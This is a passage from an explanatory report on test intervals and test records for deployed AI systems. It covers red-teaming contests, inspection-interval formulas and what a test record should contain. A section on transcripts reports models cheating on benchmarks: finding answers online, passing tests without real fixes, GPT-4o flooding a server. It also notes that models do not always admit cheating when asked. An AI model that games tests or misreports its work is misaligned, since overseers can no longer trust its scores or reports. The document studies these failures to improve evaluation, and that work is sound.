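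This also means that the share of failures it finds is a poor measure of how often the model fails in ordinary use, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The shop also cannot compare that share between rounds, because a better search finds more failures even when the agent has not changed. Replay results are comparable as long as the set and the number of tries stay the same, so the shop should report them separately from the search results.

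A permanent set also becomes less useful as models improve. Dziemian and colleagues tested attacks that had worked on one model against other models. No attack that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus worked 44 to 81% of the time on each of the other models. If the shop built its set from attacks on an old, weak version of the agent, a stronger version could pass it and still be open to attacks that a skilled person would find in an afternoon. Attacks that worked on a robust version are the most valuable to keep, especially if the supplier might later switch to a weaker model.

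### Published intervals

Microsoft suggests red-teaming high-risk agents every quarter and lower-risk agents every six months, one of the few published schedules for this testing. It advises more frequent rounds for agents that change often, and says each round should include the original attacks and any developed since. Microsoft calls the intervals "a reasonable starting cadence" and offers no data to support them.

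AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, is stricter. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, attached the July 2026 text to its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The standard requires outside experts to test an agent at least every three months for harmful outputs, answers outside its scope, invented facts, unsafe use of tools and any further risks the company has identified. The requirement on resistance to attack sets no interval, but one of the controls listed under it is comprehensive adversarial testing at least quarterly. The text does not explain the choice of three months.

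The certificate lasts 12 months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a software vendor's guide. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, warns that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test. He also describes a conflict of interest, because AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Auditors such as Schellman collect evidence and write reports, but AIUC accredits them. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because they lose money if a certified agent causes insured harm. That is a fair point, although a new company may need customers long before it has to pay many claims.

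Quarterly red-teaming, like a safety evaluation on fixed dates, needs triggers. AIUC advises banks to reassess after any material change, including new tools, wider permissions, edited instructions and new threats. It prefers to retest only the affected parts if the bank can show that the rest has not changed. For the address tool, the shop would have to test every way a customer could reach it, but could probably skip the tests for offensive language.

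Public contests have become more frequent. Dziemian and colleagues analysed a contest run by the company Gray Swan and planned to repeat it every quarter. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it took place in the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, then in April, June, July and August. The organisers write new scenarios each time, partly because published attacks go out of date quickly.

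### Penetration tests as a comparison

Companies have long hired penetration testers to break into their computer systems, but on much slower schedules. The payment card industry's security standard requires a test at least every 12 months and after significant changes. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires most financial firms to test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. At least every three years, firms that their regulators select must also undergo a threat-led penetration test, in which testers imitate real attackers against live systems. A regulator can ask for these tests more or less often. For AI applications, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tell auditors to check for an independent audit at least every 12 months and for records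 of red-teaming or penetration tests.

These intervals are a poor guide for the support agent, because the supplier can replace the model without the shop deploying anything. At the average rate Chauvin and colleagues found in 2025, a rented model would change two or three times between tests held three years apart.

Fixes to a language model are also less reliable than fixes to ordinary code. When a programmer removes a bug, the input that triggered it normally stops working for good. Further training or new instructions can make an attack on the model less likely to succeed, but a different wording may still work. If the shop instead programs the refund tool to reject a second payment on the same order, that limit holds whatever the customer writes. Ordinary penetration testing suits limits like this much better than it suits the model's responses.

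DORA's threat-led tests are still worth copying in one respect, because they examine whether the firm's staff notice an attack and respond to it, as well as whether the attack succeeds. In the next round of tests on the support agent, the shop could arrange a few harmless double refunds without telling its finance team, and record how long the team takes to notice.

### How effort changes the result

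Suppose each attempt to break the agent succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. The probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p, the chance that a single attempt finds the weakness, is 0.1%, a tester who makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of finding it, and one who makes 5,000 has more than a 99% chance. The first tester would probably report that the agent is secure, and the second that the same agent is not.

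Real attempts are not independent, partly because attackers learn. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Several models began to fail more often after a few thousand attempts, perhaps because participants were reusing a method that worked. One person produced a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The chance of success on the next attempt therefore depends on what attackers have already found, and one exceptional participant can greatly change a round's results.

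Scenarios also differ in difficulty, which has the opposite effect. Suppose one scenario in ten has a weakness that 1% of attempts find, and the other nine have none. The average success rate is again 0.1%, but 5,000 attempts on a scenario chosen at random would find a failure only 10% of the time, instead of 99%.

The contest results show the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, and 0.5% succeeded. If the attempts had been spread evenly and each had the same chance of success, attackers would have broken about 80% of the scenarios. They broke 13, or 35%. Uneven effort may explain some of the gap, but most likely some scenarios were much harder than others.

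*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports a similar result from attacks on models using many prompts and many attempts per prompt. The average success rate approached 100% much more slowly than the formula implies for a single prompt. The formula therefore helps show that effort matters, but the shop should not use it to extrapolate from 100 attempts to 5,000.

The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Contestants could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Dividing the 8,648 successes by all attempts gives 3.2%, while dividing by the 67,634 submissions gives 12.8%. If a company switched methods between rounds, its reported rate could rise or fall fourfold even if its system had not changed.

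For each round, the shop should therefore record the number of attempts, the hours spent, who took part, which tools they used and why they stopped. It should also give part of every round the same amount of testing effort as last time. If two testers spend two days on the agent each quarter and find three weaknesses in one quarter and none in the next, the agent may have improved, but there would be little reason to think so if the second round had been half as long.

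### Success rates between models and over time

Attackers in the contest broke all 13 models at least once, but their success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's capability, measured by a hard science test, and its resistance to attack, and that link could easily have been due to chance. How the developer trained the model seemed to matter more. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped with the analysis, suggests in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that such comparisons can help users choose a model. The shop could reduce its risk more by choosing a supplier with a robust model than by adding several red-teaming rounds a year.

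These rates are not forecasts for real deployments. Contestants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers usually lack. But they had only one turn to attack, and the judges generally required them to hide the attack from the user. A user who attacks the system just to get a refund might not need to hide the attack this way.

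The best evidence of change over time comes from running the same attacks on successive models. A set of 2,679 attacks from the contest worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison slightly favors the newer model, because some of the attacks were chosen for having worked on the older one. These made up at most a seventh of the set, which is too few to explain the whole difference. Gemini 3 Pro was much more resistant to these attacks, though nobody had yet spent weeks looking for new ones against it.

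Newer contests show that large differences remain. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results, lists a contest from November 2026 with 24 models. Attackers succeeded on 0.3% of attempts against the most robust model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and on 11.4% against the least robust, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The models, tasks and participants differed between the two contests, so the results don't show that the best models improved slightly or that the worst declined.

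The tracker's benchmarks are easier to compare because they fix the attacker's effort. One measures the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons, though a real attacker can try more than once. In November, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon.

### Automated tests, expert rounds and bounties

An organisation can test every release automatically, bring in experts from time to time, or offer a standing bounty to anyone who reports a weakness.

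Automated tests are cheap enough to run after every change, but a clean result may only mean the tool is weak. Zhou and colleagues tested four automated red-teaming tools on 46 scenarios in ten real applications, including a shop and a banking assistant. Each tool succeeded 21 to 25% of the time, and together they broke 18 scenarios. The agents may have resisted well in the other 28, or the tools may have attacked badly. A company can check its tool by running it on an old version of its system with known weaknesses. If the tool misses most of them, it would be unwise to trust a clean result on the new version.

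Experts cost far more per attempt, but they can follow up a strange response, combine several small weaknesses and question the assumptions behind the test. Outsiders are also less likely to share the developer's blind spots. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between assessors who check how a developer did its own tests and those who apply independent methods. Checking the developer's work is easier, but it could miss the same attacks the developer missed. Independence is also limited when the developer chooses the experts, pays them and decides what they may attack.

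A bounty attracts more people and continues between rounds. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed had $40,000 in prizes, or about 15 cents per attempt and less than $5 per successful attack, not counting the cost of running the models and judging. A small shop can't expect costs that low, because hundreds of people are unlikely to compete to attack its refund bot. If nobody claims the bounty, the shop doesn't know whether anyone tried. A bounty also needs a safe copy of the system, or it pays people to attack real customers.

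| Method | Cost | Coverage | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests on every release | Low per attempt | Many variants of known attacks, fewer attacks that depend on context | Low if the developer chooses the tool and settings |
| Periodic expert rounds | High per attempt | Deep, but limited by time and the experts' skills | Higher with outsiders, though the company pays them |
| Standing bounty | Prizes, plus staff to check reports | Potentially wide, but the effort is uneven and often unknown | High for the attackers, but the company sets the rules |

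For the summariser, automated tests on every release and a short red-teaming round every six months are probably enough. Running a bounty would cost more than most of the mistakes it could prevent.

The support agent needs automated tests after every change, including changes by the supplier, and a round of expert red-teaming every quarter. The expert rounds should cover the refund and address tools as well as the model. The shop could skip a public bounty at first, but it should give customers an easy way to report a trick and run a new test after each report.

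After each retraining of the loan model, automated tests can check whether small, plausible changes to an application produce a much better score. People who know how applicants commit fraud should do a deeper round of testing at least once a year, and sooner if the lender starts using a new data source. A public bounty is a bad fit because it would invite strangers to submit false applications and could teach them how to improve a bad borrower's score.

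The frontier model's developer should use all three methods. Automated tests can run on each version during training. Outside experts should attack the model before release and about once a quarter afterwards, with extra rounds whenever it gains new tools or wider access. A standing bounty is worth the money here because the developer can attract skilled attackers and one weakness can affect every product built on the model. Dangerous findings need a private reporting channel, and the developer should limit bounties on biological and chemical weapons to vetted people.

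## Calculating how often to test

If no rule sets a testing interval, an organisation can calculate one by weighing the cost of testing against the cost of finding faults late. The method comes from reliability engineering, where it applies to equipment that can fail unnoticed, such as a hospital's standby generator.

### The basic formula

Suppose a test costs c dollars, harmful changes arrive at random λ times a year, and each does k dollars of harm per year until a test finds it. An organisation that tests every T years pays for 1/T tests a year. A harmful change is equally likely to arrive at any point between two tests, so on average it goes unnoticed for T/2. The yearly cost is therefore about

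C(T) = c/T + λkT/2.

Longer intervals make the first term smaller and the second larger. The slope, −c/T² + λk/2, is zero at

T = √(2c / (λk)),

which is the cheapest interval. At that point the two terms are equal, which gives a quick check on an existing schedule. An organisation that loses much more to undetected faults than it spends on tests is testing too rarely.

*Inspection Policies*, a chapter of Nakagawa's textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, derives the same formula and notes that it has the same form as a classic rule for how often to reorder stock.

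| System | Cost per test (c) | Harmful changes a year (λ) | Harm per year unnoticed (k) | Cheapest interval | Yearly cost at that interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | $500 | 1 | $10,000 | 115 days | $3,200 |
| Support agent | $2,000 | 4 | $500,000 | 16 days | $89,000 |
| Loan model | $5,000 | 2 | $2 million | 18 days | $200,000 |

All the inputs are assumptions. For the summariser, k could be 200 hours of wasted staff time a year at $50 an hour. The support agent's four changes match those in March, June, September and November. Its k would be right if a harmful change made the agent mishandle 5% of 100,000 requests a year, at a cost of $100 per mishandled request. For the loan model, k corresponds to about 60 extra defaults a year at $33,000 each.

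Real costs are seldom public. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studies a company whose AI agent interviews job applicants. The company paid reviewers $7,806 a month to score recordings roughly every two weeks. That is about $3,600 a round, so $2,000 for the support agent is at least the right order of magnitude.

The formula is an approximation that is most accurate when few intervals contain a harmful change. The textbook's exact condition, e^(λT) − (1 + λT) = λc/k, shortens the summariser's interval to 110 days and changes the other two by less than a day.

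### When the inputs are guesses

Nobody knows λ precisely, but the interval is inversely proportional to its square root, so an error in λ causes a proportionally smaller error in the interval. If λ is four times as high, the interval halves.

| System | λ a quarter as high | λ as assumed | λ four times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | 231 days | 115 days | 58 days |
| Support agent | 33 days | 16 days | 8 days |
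| Loan model | 37 days | 18 days | 9 days |

The cost of a wrong guess is smaller still. With an interval twice as long as the best one, the shop spends half as much on tests and loses twice as much to undetected faults. The two amounts are equal at the best interval, so the total rises by 25%. If the shop believes only that λ is between 1 and 16, it can use 4 and pay at most 25% more than the minimum. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* gives a more formal solution for an unknown failure rate, which minimizes the worst-case cost.

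A clean history also gives an upper bound on λ. If the shop has watched its agent closely for two years without seeing a harmful change, λ is probably below 3/2 = 1.5 a year, by the same reasoning as the 3/n bound for clean test runs.

More elaborate schedules gain very little. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) compared the best possible schedule for a part that wears out with three simpler approximations. The approximations cost at most 0.5% more, and the paper recommends using whichever is convenient. For an AI system, an error that small is negligible compared with the uncertainty about λ and k.

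The formula also assumes that faults appear suddenly. Zhang and Esposito derive a version for gradual drift,

h = √(2c / (κq)),

where h is the interval, q measures how fast the agent's reliability wanders and κ how costly it is to misjudge it. They could not calculate h because they did not know what failures cost the company. Instead, they estimated how long a result stays useful. After about five weeks without a test, the company could no longer tell whether its agent had changed as much as it did around its biggest update. The range of uncertainty runs from 1 to 21 weeks, because the estimate rests on only 14 rounds of scores.

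Much of the change in the agent's overall score came in a few steps, including a large one in late May that matched no update in the company's records. The sudden-fault formula fits this pattern reasonably well. But because a step can occur without a recorded update, a company can't estimate λ just by counting its own updates.

### Delays that more testing cannot shorten

Finding a fault does not stop the harm. If the shop needs R years to fix each fault, the yearly cost becomes

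c/T + λk(T/2 + R).

The best interval stays the same, but the extra term can be larger than everything else. If each fix takes 30 days, the support agent does about $164,000 of harm a year while the shop waits for fixes, compared with $45,000 while the shop waits for tests. The shop would gain more from a switch that sends all refunds to a human within an hour than from testing every week.

If fixes go out only on fixed dates, frequent tests may be worth even less. Zhang and Esposito show that an evaluation has no value if its result cannot change what the company repairs or when. The company they studied got new scores every two weeks but changed its live agent only three times in five months. After the April update, serious failures rose for several weeks before they started to fall.

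The loan model has a longer delay, because a borrower can take a year to default. At the assumed rates, a year's wait costs 2 × $2 million × 1 = $4 million, twenty times the $200,000 in the table. The 18-day interval therefore makes sense only for faults that show up immediately, such as a broken income field or a new kind of applicant. For concept drift, the lender should look for earlier evidence, such as missed payments after three months. These don't predict default perfectly, but a perfect predictor at three months would save $3 million a year, so even a rough one could be worth far more than extra tests.

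Retraining takes time too, and the old model keeps making predictions until its replacement is ready. *When to Retrain* (2026) reports that companies commonly retrain on a fixed schedule, partly because there is little evidence on when a smarter rule does better. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) argues that the schedule should depend on the cost of retraining, the cost of mistakes and how well the model will perform in future. Much the same considerations apply to testing. A retrained model can be worse than the old one, so the lender has to test it before using it.

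### Tests that miss faults

So far, every test has found every fault. Suppose instead that a test catches a fault with probability d. The fault waits T/2 on average for the first test, then another T for each test that misses it. The average number of misses is 1/d − 1, so the mean delay is

T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2).

If d is 0.5, the delay is 1.5T, three times as long as with a perfect test. The cheapest interval becomes

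T = √(2c / (λk)) × √(d / (2 − d)),

and Kaio and Osaki arrive at the same correction. For the support agent, a test that misses half of all faults should run every 9 days instead of every 16, and the yearly cost rises from $89,000 to $155,000.

The shop could also buy a better test, such as one that costs $4,000 per run and catches 90% of faults. The best interval would then be 21 days and the yearly cost $140,000, so the shop would save $15,000 a year while testing less than half as often. The lowest yearly cost is proportional to √(c(2 − d)/d), so a test that catches 90% of faults is worth up to about 2.5 times the price of one that catches half.

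The better test is not always the clear choice. In one of Li's experiments, using a cheap grader that passed some answers to a better one cost 28% as much as using the better grader throughout, but it missed the drift in 53% of runs instead of 2%. If each run counts as one test, the formula rates the two options as nearly equal.

These calculations assume that each test has an independent chance of finding the fault. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), a study of inspections for hidden computing clusters, makes the same assumption: if one visit finds a cluster with probability d, two visits both miss it with probability (1 − d)². This is plausible for an inspector, who might overlook a rack one day and notice it the next, but not for a fixed set of test requests that never mentions gift cards, which will miss a gift-card fault every time.

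The difference can be expensive. Suppose the agent's routine test always catches half of the harmful changes and never the other half, which the shop finds only in a yearly review. The average detection rate is still 0.5, but the two changes a year that the test cannot detect go unnoticed for six months on average. They cost 2 × $500,000 × 0.5 = $500,000 a year, however often the shop runs the test.

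*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, shows the same effect for a safety valve in a plant that shuts down for a full test only every four years. The valve has a 3.2% chance of failing when needed. Adding a quick test every three months, which can detect only some kinds of failure, cuts this to 1.5%. Even an hourly quick test would not cut it below 1.4%, because the other kinds of failure would still go undetected until the full test. Once the quick test is reasonably frequent, it makes more sense to widen what it covers than to run it more often.

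Engineers can also replace a part on a schedule even when its tests are clean. *Scheduling Preventive Maintenance as a Function of an Imperfect Inspection Interval* (He, Maillart and Prokopyev, 2015) chooses the interval between tests together with the number of tests between overhauls. A language model has no "as new" condition to restore, so the nearest equivalent is to replace the test questions. *Some insights into the effect of maintenance quality for a protection system* (Berrade, Scarf and Cavalcante) shows that if false alarms are common and every alarm leads to an expensive replacement, the best policy may be not to inspect at all.

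### How safety engineers link the interval to the class

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has its own risk classes, called safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level limits the average probability that a system fails when needed. A typical system is a shutdown valve with its sensors and controls, which may sit idle for years before it has to work.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, explain how this depends on testing. If hidden faults occur at a rate λ, the probability that the part has failed by time t after a test is about λt. Averaged over an interval of length T, that gives

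average failure probability ≈ λT/2.

One of their examples has a part that develops two hidden faults per million hours, or about one every 57 years. The limits below come from The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), and the intervals follow from the formula.

| Level | Failure probability must be below | Longest test interval for this part |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10% | 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 1% | 14 months |
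| SIL 3 | 0.1% | 42 days |
| SIL 4 | 0.01% | 4 days |

A stricter class therefore requires the operator to test more often or buy a more reliable part. Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* reports that a related standard for the process industry requires the calculated failure probability to determine the test frequency. The EU AI Act has no comparable calculation for its risk classes.

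A company could copy the idea by limiting the share of time that each class of system may run with an undetected harmful change. At the cheapest intervals, that share is 16% for the summariser, 9% for the support agent and 5% for the loan model. To cut the agent's share to 1%, the shop would have to test it every 1.8 days and spend $400,000 a year.

A second safeguard would be cheaper. When either of two independent parts is enough to prevent harm, the probability that both have failed is about (λT)²/3. If the shop added an independent check on refunds that failed as often as the agent, and tested both every 16 days, both would be faulty only about 1% of the time. In practice, some faults disable both parts at once. If a tenth of faults did so, which is the figure the 61508 Association uses for valves, both parts would be faulty nearly 2% of the time. A second language model from the same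 supplier would probably share many more faults with the agent than a programmed payment limit would.

The parallel has limits. HSE notes that the simple formula applies only to systems that have to act at most about once a year, but the support agent handles hundreds of requests a day. For the agent, λT/2 measures time spent in a faulty state, and many customers may encounter the fault before the next test. Hardware engineers also often have failure data on many similar parts, while the shop has only one agent and a rough guess at its failure rate.

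### Where the formula fails

The formula treats harmful changes as random, but many arrive with releases. The shop knew about its new return policy in June and its address tool in September, so it could have tested both before customers used them. If those tests had caught the faults, only two unannounced changes a year would remain, and the routine interval would lengthen from 16 to 23 days. Zhang and Esposito also recommend basing the interval on changes that a company cannot explain from its own log.

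Attackers who know the test dates can strike just after a test and go undetected for the whole interval, instead of the half they would get on average by striking at random. For the support agent, that shortens the best interval from 16 days to 11 or 12. Keeping the dates secret helps, but attackers may also hide when a test is due. In the study of hidden computing clusters, an inspection can fail because the operator switches the machines off before the inspector arrives.

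Some harm is too large or too fast for any delay to be acceptable. Suppose a frontier model's evaluation costs $1 million, a dangerous change happens once a year, and the harm runs at $1 billion a year. The formula gives 16 days, the same as for the refund agent, and at that interval the expected harm is still $22 million a year. A developer might accept that if the harm were only money lost gradually, but accepting it would make no sense if the harm came from one attack that killed people on the first day.

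In such cases, the developer must test the model before release and withhold it if it fails. The developer still needs to test at regular intervals, but only to catch dangers that the first test missed or that appeared later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a developer for tying evaluations to noticeable gains in capability, because by the time someone notices a gain, it may be too large for the existing safeguards. It recommends testing frequently whether or not anyone has noticed a gain.

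The support agent has a smaller version of this problem. Once a double-refund trick spreads on a forum, the shop could lose more in a weekend than the formula predicts for months. A programmed limit on refunds protects the shop better than more frequent testing.

### A schedule for the four systems

One test rarely suits every purpose. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide for companies, recommends running cheap checks on every change and expensive ones less often, as well as after an incident or a move to a new model. The formula supports this because it gives cheaper tests shorter intervals. If the shop automated its $2,000 test so that each run cost $20, the best interval would fall from 16 days to 1.6.

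For drift checks, the schedule uses the intervals calculated above. For safety evaluations, it assumes a full evaluation costs four times as much as a drift check and only needs to catch the quarter of harmful changes that the drift check misses. Each assumption doubles the interval, so an evaluation is due every 462 days for the summariser, 65 for the support agent and 73 for the loan model. The table rounds these intervals down. Entries marked "rule" are required by law, those marked "guidance" come from a published recommendation or voluntary code, and those marked "calculated" come from the formulas and assumptions above.

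| Test | Summariser | Support agent | Loan model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift checks | Every 4 months (calculated) | Every 2 weeks (calculated) | Every 2 weeks (calculated) | Daily (calculated) |
| Safety evaluations | Yearly (calculated) | Every 2 months (calculated) | Every 2 months (calculated) | Every 6 months (guidance) |
| Red-teaming | Every 6 months (guidance) | Quarterly (guidance) | Yearly (rule, where DORA applies) | Quarterly (guidance) |
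| Triggers for an extra test | New model or tool (guidance) | New model, tool or instructions, or a new attack (guidance) | Substantial modification (rule, from December 2027) | New release (rule); other changes listed in the EU Code (guidance) |

The frontier model's daily check is based on a limit on how much of the time a harmful change can be present undetected, instead of on cost. If the developer allows this 1% of the time and expects four harmful changes a year, the interval is 2 × 0.01/4 = 0.005 years, or 1.8 days. A fixed set of automated prompts is cheap enough to run that often. The six-month evaluation follows the EU Code, including its exceptions.

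The red-teaming intervals for the summariser and the support agent come from Microsoft. The table uses the interval for high-risk agents for the frontier model, since the Code sets none. The loan model's entry is the weakest in the table because DORA's yearly test may not include trying to fool the model with a false application. The lender should add that test itself.

The lender may also have too few applicants in two weeks for a useful comparison, so the check it runs every two weeks should cover applicants from the last few months. The loan model's safety evaluation compares error rates between groups. Those rates depend on which borrowers default, so the evaluation can use only loans whose outcomes are already known.

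Most of the calculated entries depend on guesses about λ, which each organisation should replace with estimates from its own counts. If the shop finds three harmful changes in its first year, its best estimate of λ is 3, with a 95% range of about 0.6 to 9. If its test catches only 60% of faults each time, a few may go undetected until the next round, so that estimate is likely to be too low. A year with no findings is a reason to lengthen the interval only if the shop has checked that its test can find faults.

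## What a test record has to contain

An organisation can count harmful changes from year to year only if its tests are comparable, and that depends on what it records about each test. The record should let another tester repeat the test and let an auditor judge the decision that followed.

### A record for the support agent

Suppose the shop tests its support agent in September, before customers can use the version with the address tool. It measures how often the agent pays refunds it shouldn't, and the limit is still 5 in 1,000.

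The shop can record only the model's name, because the supplier keeps the model's weights private. If the shop ran the model itself, it could identify the model by a hash of its weights. A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Measure wrongful refunds before the address tool goes live |
| Model | Supplier's dated model name; no weight hash available |
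| System prompt | Version 14, full text attached |
| Tools | Refunds 2.3, order lookup 1.8, address lookup 1.0, all on a test copy of the shop |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, medium reasoning effort, at most 800 tokens per reply |
| Test set | Refund requests, version 4: 1,000 requests that no engineer used for tuning |
| Attempts | One per request |
| Grader | Language model (dated version, grading prompt 3), plus a program that checks payments (version 1.2) |
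| Transcripts | All 1,009, including nine that timed out |
| Errors | Nine timeouts, each run again once |
| Exclusions | Two requests, because the test payment server crashed |
| Result | 1 wrongful refund in 998 requests; 95% upper bound 0.47% |
| Threshold | Upper bound below 0.5% |
| Decision | Launch the address tool |
| Signatories | Test engineer, head of customer service |

If the two excluded requests had both ended in wrongful refunds, the result would have been 3 in 1,000, with an upper bound of nearly 0.8%, and the agent would have failed. An auditor therefore needs to know why each request was excluded and what the agent did before the server crashed.

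Most of the technical fields also appear in NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of public bodies in nine countries and the EU. It advises testers to record which company served the model, because companies can run the same model with different input limits or degrees of compression. It also warns that answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, which is meant to make a model always choose its most likely token. Another tester may therefore be unable to reproduce the answers exactly, and will need the originals.

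The guidance does not cover how to interpret results. For an audit, the record also needs the threshold, the decision and the signatories. Without them, an auditor could see that the agent paid one wrongful refund but not whether anyone had judged that acceptable.

### How a missing field can hide a decline

Suppose the shop also uses a language model to grade how well the agent handles conversations. In June, the agent handles 900 of 1,000 conversations well, and the grader passes exactly those, for a score of 90%. By September the agent has got worse and handles only 880 well. But the grader's supplier has released a new version, which also passes 30% of the bad conversations. The September score is

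880 + 0.3 × 120 = 916, or 91.6%.

If the record leaves out the grader's version, the agent appears to have improved by 1.6 percentage points. Recording the version lets the shop see that the scores are not comparable and run the new grader on June's transcripts. Those would score 93.0%, which shows the decline.

Grader changes of this kind are common. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, found that an upgrade within one model family moved scores by up to 13% of the scale. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave the same research proposals to old and new versions of three open models. Two of the new versions were more lenient on average, contrary to the common assumption that newer graders are harsher. For one of these, Mistral-Small, the average was also misleading. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and the upgrade changed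 59% of the selection when Zhang and Yang picked the top 30%.

The old grader may no longer be available to compare against. During the essay study, a provider cut off access to one of the versions. The shop can guard against this by regularly rescoring a fixed set, as in Li's method. In the essay study, rescoring only 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, though detecting smaller shifts takes more essays.

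The record should also include what the software did when it could not read the grader's answer, since it may have substituted a default score. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that letting graders debate could change their decisions substantially. But without logs of how the software read the answers, nobody could tell whether the debate had caused the change.

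Leaving out the number of attempts can be just as misleading. Suppose the agent solves 80% of requests on one try in June but 60% in September. If the September test allows two independent tries and counts the better one, the score is 1 − 0.4² = 84%, and the agent appears to have improved since June.

### Why the transcripts matter

A score can mislead even when every setting is recorded, because a model may pass a test in a way the test's designers did not intend. In 2025, CAISI searched the transcripts of its earlier tests for such cases.

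CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it gave them to three language models. Each reviewer model received the transcript, the original score, information about the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat on that test, with examples of what did and didn't count. The reviewers rated their confidence in each suspected case from 1 to 10 and identified the messages involved. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and people checked every reported case in which cheating had succeeded.

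| Test | Unintended method | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 hacking exercises) | Find the answer online | 3 by GPT-5, 1 by o3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 programming tasks) | Look up the fix in a newer version of the software | 2 by o3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 programming tasks) | Write code that passes the tests without properly fixing the fault | 5 by o4-mini |
| CVE-Bench (15 hacking tasks) | Cause the required damage without using the specified weakness | Several models, no totals given |

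In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular flaw to make a server hang. It flooded the server with random data instead, and the automatic grader accepted this because the server had stopped responding.

Five cases in 498 tasks add only one percentage point to a score, which might not change any decision. But the reviewers could have missed others, and unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model in CAISI's Cybench analysis tried to guess the secret answer to at least one exercise.

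A test record has to state how the testers counted cheating, because for newer models this can change the result greatly. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the time a human needs for software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

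Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. In UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tasks. When asked afterwards, the models did not always admit it, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

Transcripts can also show that a score is too low. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) investigated an unexpectedly poor result on Cybench and found that the model had refused some steps as too dangerous. They could not measure the problem by searching for words such as "sorry", because models refused in many different ways.

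Dubois and colleagues suggest removing incomplete runs before analysing transcripts. That makes sense for a working copy, but the shop's archive has to keep the incomplete runs, because otherwise a tester could cancel any run that was going badly and leave no trace of it.

### Recording the plan before the test

A complete record of one test is little use if the shop can choose which test to show. Suppose the agent's true rate of wrongful refunds is 0.5%, which is the limit. It passes a test of 1,000 requests only if it makes at most one wrongful refund, which happens about 4% of the time. If the shop runs five tests on fresh requests and keeps only the best, its chance of a pass rises to nearly 20%.

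Medicine and psychology had similar problems with selective reporting, and many researchers there now register their plans in advance. Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose the same for AI in *PREP-Eval*. Evaluators would file a plan in a time-stamped repository before collecting data, and explain any departures from it in the final report. The plan can stay private. The shop's plan for September would set the test-set version, the grader, the number of requests and attempts, the threshold, and the rules for exclusions and reruns.

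Each plan also needs a serial number, and each number needs a result or a signed explanation of why there is none. Otherwise the shop could file five plans and show the auditor only the one whose test went well. NAAIMES advises testers to label each run as debugging, development or final. The shop should fix the label before the run starts, so that nobody can relabel a failed final test as a debugging run.

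The shop could still run a test in secret and then register a plan for a test that it knows the agent will pass. Carro and colleagues think that outside review discourages this, because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan, such as different requests or a stricter threshold. The shop could then no longer rely on the secret result.

### Turning the record into a hash

Once the shop has a plan or a finished record, it can compute a hash so that later changes are detectable. But two files can contain the same facts and still have different hashes. For example, these lines mean the same thing:

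`{"failures": 1, "result": "pass"}`

`{"result": "pass", "failures": 1}`

A hash depends on the exact bytes, so it changes if the software reorders the fields, adds a space, uses a different date format or writes 0.50 instead of 0.5. If an auditor's software might rebuild the record from a database, both sides need to use the same canonical form, a set of rules that gives every record exactly one sequence of bytes.

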